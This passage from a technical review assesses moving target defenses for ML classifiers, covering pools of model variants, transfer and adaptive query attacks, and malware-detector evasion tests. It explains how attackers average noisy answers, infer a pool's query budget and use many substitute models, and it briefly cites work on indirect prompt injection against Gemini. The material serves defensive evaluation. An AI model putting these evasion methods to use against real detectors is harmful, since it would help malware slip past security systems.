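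Chen and colleagues replaced the single network with a pool of ten. They made each variant by adding noise of up to 10% to each weight of the base model, then retraining it on forgeries of a different typical size. They also adversarially trained some of the variants, and the pool decided by majority vote. On a simulated grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), the pool detected up to 94.2% of the adversarial forgeries. Detection improved as they adversarially trained more variants, but leveled off at about six.

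They then combined the pool with a moving target defense in the grid itself. Devices on some lines can change the lines' reactance, which affects how power flows. After such a change, forgeries based on the old settings may no longer look consistent. Larger changes make forgeries easier to detect but make the grid run less efficiently.

| Defense | Forgeries detected | Preparation time | Rise in operating cost |
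|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of ten, six hardened | 94.2% | 3,832 seconds | None |
| Large line changes, one retrained network | Over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
| Small line changes, pool of ten, one hardened | Over 99% | 1,551 seconds | 0.1% |

The operator therefore did not need a pool to detect more than 99% of the forgeries, but a pool gave the same result with much smaller changes to the lines. Without a pool, those smaller changes detected only 9% on this grid.

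The comparison with older defenses has the same flaw as Morphence's table. Chen and colleagues report that four fixed defenses, two of them forms of adversarial training, detected none of the forgeries. They assumed that the attacker had the current settings of those defenses, but they made the forgeries for the pool on the base model. Their attack, a version of C&W, also keeps the smallest change that makes the score for "no attack" equal the score for "attack", so a slightly different network is likely to catch the resulting examples.

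A stronger test would let the attacker learn from the defense as it changes. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) does this for a defense that changes a grid's line settings. The attacker learns what normal readings look like from readings taken after earlier changes, then forges new ones. The test measures how often the grid's consistency check detects the forgeries as the attacker gets more past readings. It involves no pool of classifiers, but someone could test Morphence similarly by giving an attacker the answers of one, two, then ten retired pools and measuring how well the attack works on the next pool.

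### Better transfer attacks and pools of substitutes

The attacks on Morphence were weak by current standards, even as tests of transfer. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 tests covered 13 models, including ResNet-50 itself and five defenses. In those tests, one-step FGSM succeeded 30.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.9% for GRA.

The choice of attack mattered far more for some defenses than for others. Against HGD, which tries to remove the adversarial change before classifying the image, the success rate rose from 8.8% with FGSM to 73.6% with GRA. Against an adversarially trained network, it rose only from 40.0% to 49.7%. A researcher who tested both defenses only with FGSM would have concluded that HGD was much safer. A pool that relies on its variants disagreeing could also look safe when tested with a weak transfer attack, because such an attack exploits features that only some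 models share.

Wang and colleagues also ran published attacks with the same settings and found that some did no better than older ones. They blame unfair comparisons in earlier papers. An attack's publication date is therefore a poor guide to its strength.

Attackers can use model diversity too. An adversarial example made to fool several substitute models has to exploit weaknesses they share, and an unknown target is more likely to have those weaknesses as well. In 2025, Yang and colleagues compared three ways to use 20 available trained ImageNet networks as substitutes, changing pixel values by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives average success rates against eight other networks, four of them defended, and the rate against one of the eight, a vision transformer.

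| Substitutes | Average success | Success on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| The same four at every step | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| Four drawn at random from 20 at each step | 88.4% | 77.3% |
| All 20 at every step | 93.2% | 85.5% |

Drawing four of the 20 networks at random for each step took no more computation than using the same four throughout, while using all 20 took five times as much. Over the attack's ten steps, the random draws include about 18 of the 20 networks on average. In a smaller comparison, using three of four networks at each step, in rotation, worked almost exactly as well as using all four.

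All 20 substitutes were convolutional networks, yet their adversarial examples fooled a vision transformer more than 75% of the time. Variants made from one base model are far more alike than a convolutional network and a transformer. The experiment attacked single networks, so it did not measure a success rate against a pool, but it shows that differences between models protect much less when the attacker has many models to learn from. An attacker targeting Morphence could build those models by applying the published method to a copy of the base model.

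### Attacks that take the defense into account

Each attack so far treats the defense as an ordinary classifier. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of how the defense works, and it can reduce accuracy much more. When Dbouk and Shanbhag replaced a standard attack with one built for random draws, the accuracy of the system that drew at random from three DVERGE networks fell from 43% to 15%.

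Researchers now expect this kind of test well beyond image classification. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers instructions hidden in material that Google's Gemini models read. It accepts attacks that ignore the defense as a baseline, but warns that a capable attacker who knows about a defense will probably optimize against it. It supports this warning by citing Carlini and colleagues, who also wrote the guidelines that Amich and Eshete cite for choosing the C&W attack.

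For a defense that answers randomly, the usual adaptive attack is expectation over transformation, the averaging method described earlier. If M₁(x), …, M_k(x) are the scores that the system returns for the same input on k separate draws, the attacker works with

(1/k) Σ M_i(x).

When scores vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of σ, the average of k scores has a typical error of σ/√k. Suppose σ is 0.10 and the attacker wants to know whether a small alteration lowers the pool's average score for the right class by 0.02. Comparing one answer from before the alteration with one from after would be useless, because the random variation is five times as large as the effect. With 400 answers for each version, each average has a typical error of 0.005, and the effect is easy to see.

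An attacker uses those 800 queries to test only one alteration, so a limit of 1,000 would be reached during the second comparison. Randomness and a query limit can therefore strengthen each other against someone who has only query access. An attacker who has the weights of ten equally likely variants can calculate the exact average without any queries.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that averaging a defense's answers reduces random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place. Averaging therefore doesn't help against a defense that isn't random, such as one that always distorts the scores in the same misleading direction. For this reason, the paper runs two adaptive attacks, one that averages and one that looks for exploitable patterns in the defense, and reports the result of whichever succeeds more often.

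No single adaptive attack is enough to test every pool. Averaging the answers to repeated queries suits MTDeep when several networks share the queries, but it gives no new information about Morphence, which returns the same answer to a repeated query until the pool expires. A proper test of Morphence would use the weights of all ten variants to attack its rule of returning the most confident variant's answer, then try the resulting images on later pools. The 2021 tests did neither with full access. More recent pool tests also have gaps. *MorphStrata* doesn't state which models' gradients it used, and the attacker in the *HybridMTD* tests targeted only four of ten networks.

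### An independent test on malware

The broadest outside test so far covers malware detection. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four moving target defenses, Morphence, MTDeep, DeepMTD (earlier called fMTD) and StratDef, along with two voting ensembles and a single adversarially trained network. Rashid and Such created StratDef but not the other three moving target defenses, so the study isn't an independent test of StratDef.

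The tests used two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. Each program is represented by a list of thousands of ones and zeros, each recording whether the program has a particular feature, such as a permission or system call. The classifier labels each program as malware or benign. All the defenses were more than 90% accurate on unaltered programs.

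An attack changes the list of a program's features so that the classifier labels malware as benign. Rashid and Such allowed only changes that should leave the program working. On the SLEIPNIR dataset, the attacker could add features but not remove them, which made attacks harder. Rashid and Such altered the lists without building or running the corresponding programs, so their results show that such malware would evade the classifier if someone could build it.

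One attacker saw only the labels that the system returned, and the other also had its training data. Neither had the models or their settings, or knew that the target was a moving target defense, so both knew much less than an attacker who has the whole pool. The table shows how often the first attacker still succeeded. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepared the examples on substitute models, while in a query attack, the attacker prepared them by querying the target directly.

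| Attack with access to labels only | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, average | 56% | 12.9% | 50.3% |
| Transfer, highest | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Query, average | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Query, highest | 99% | 91% | 100% |

The transfer figures, including the 96.3%, are shares of the examples that had already fooled the attacker's substitute models, not of all the malware tested. They vary widely between defenses. Transfer attacks succeeded about 1% of the time on average against Morphence on SLEIPNIR, and less than 1% of the time against StratDef on AndroZoo. But query attacks got past both defenses on the same datasets. Most of the systems failed after fewer than 100 queries on the Android data and fewer than 150 on the Windows data.

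Access to the training data usually made query attacks more successful, with success rates peaking at 99%, 94% and 100%, but it did not always help transfer attacks. Rashid and Such suggest that substitute models trained on the target's outputs may match the target better than those trained on its training data. If so, keeping the training data secret protects a pool less than one might expect.

### Defenses that did not move

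Rashid and Such also sent each successful example 100 times to see how often it worked. Against Morphence, MTDeep, DeepMTD and the voting ensembles, the average success rate was 100%. Only StratDef was less predictable, with examples from the transfer attack working on 95% of attempts on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65.4% on AndroZoo. Examples from the query attack worked against StratDef every time on DREBIN and a little over half the time on the other two datasets.

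For Morphence, this result follows from its selection rule, since 100 attempts usually fit within one pool's budget. The result provides little evidence about how well replacing the pool works.

MTDeep failed for a different reason. Its game is meant to set the probability of choosing each network, but in these experiments the best solution always sent every query to the same one, which made MTDeep an ordinary fixed classifier. As the previous section explained, this can be the correct solution to the game, but it removes the uncertainty that a moving target defense is supposed to create.

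DeepMTD makes new variants only when the system is idle, and its predictions hardly changed during the tests. Its results are therefore those of a fixed ensemble that votes. Rashid and Such found that most of the defenses, including these two, were no better than the single adversarially trained network.

### A query budget that outsiders can discover

Morphence changed during the experiments, but an outsider could detect the changes. When Rashid and Such sent the same input up to 10,000 times, the prediction changed between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000. From these changes alone, they inferred that the pool expired about every 1,000 queries, a setting the defense relies on. Their estimate was of the right order of magnitude for that installation.

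An attacker who knows the budget can try to finish before it runs out, and many of the successful attacks in the study needed only about a tenth of it. Timing the attack is harder on a busy service, where the attacker can't see how many queries other users have sent. However, the long stretches without a change suggest that several successive pools gave this input the same label, so an attacker may not need to finish in time.

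### False alarms

Robustness alone is a poor measure of a malware detector, because one that labels everything malware would stop every evasion attack. Rashid and Such sent each defense more than 1,000 queries, 10% to 90% of them adversarial, and counted how many benign programs it flagged.

Morphence and veto voting had higher false positive rates than most other defenses at every proportion of attacks. This is expected of veto voting, which labels a program malware if any of its models does. Morphence's rule can have a similar effect, because one variant that is very confident a program is malicious overrules all the others. Some of Morphence's apparent resistance to attack on SLEIPNIR may therefore come from being more likely to label any program malware.

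The burden of false positives depends on how many benign programs the detector scans. At a false positive rate of 2%, a company that scans 100,000 clean files a day gets 2,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attacks. StratDef had a better balance of accuracy and false alarms, though here too the system's creators did the testing.

### What Rashid and Such recommend

Rashid and Such still consider moving target defenses promising for malware detection, provided that the system actually changes. They advise defenders to avoid designs that behave like fixed classifiers in practice, and to change models on a schedule or at random so that users' queries don't determine when the models change. They also advise defenders to assume that attackers will learn settings such as the query budget. Choosing among models at prediction time would make the budget harder to infer, because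 an outsider couldn't tell whether a changed answer came from a new pool or from a different model in the same pool.

They also recommend mixing kinds of model, such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes with the widest possible margin). There is less evidence for this. They credit the better results of both StratDef and Morphence partly to models other than neural networks, but Morphence as Amich and Eshete designed it contains only neural networks made from one base model. StratDef is therefore the main example, and it also differs from the other systems in how it selects models.

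Rashid and Such's last recommendation is to combine the pool with a system that looks for suspicious patterns across queries, such as a long series of slightly different inputs. In most of the query attacks, the defenses handled each input separately, so the attacker needed only enough attempts to succeed. A system that detected the series could switch to other models early or replace the pool before the budget ran out. Rashid and Such did not build or test such a combination.
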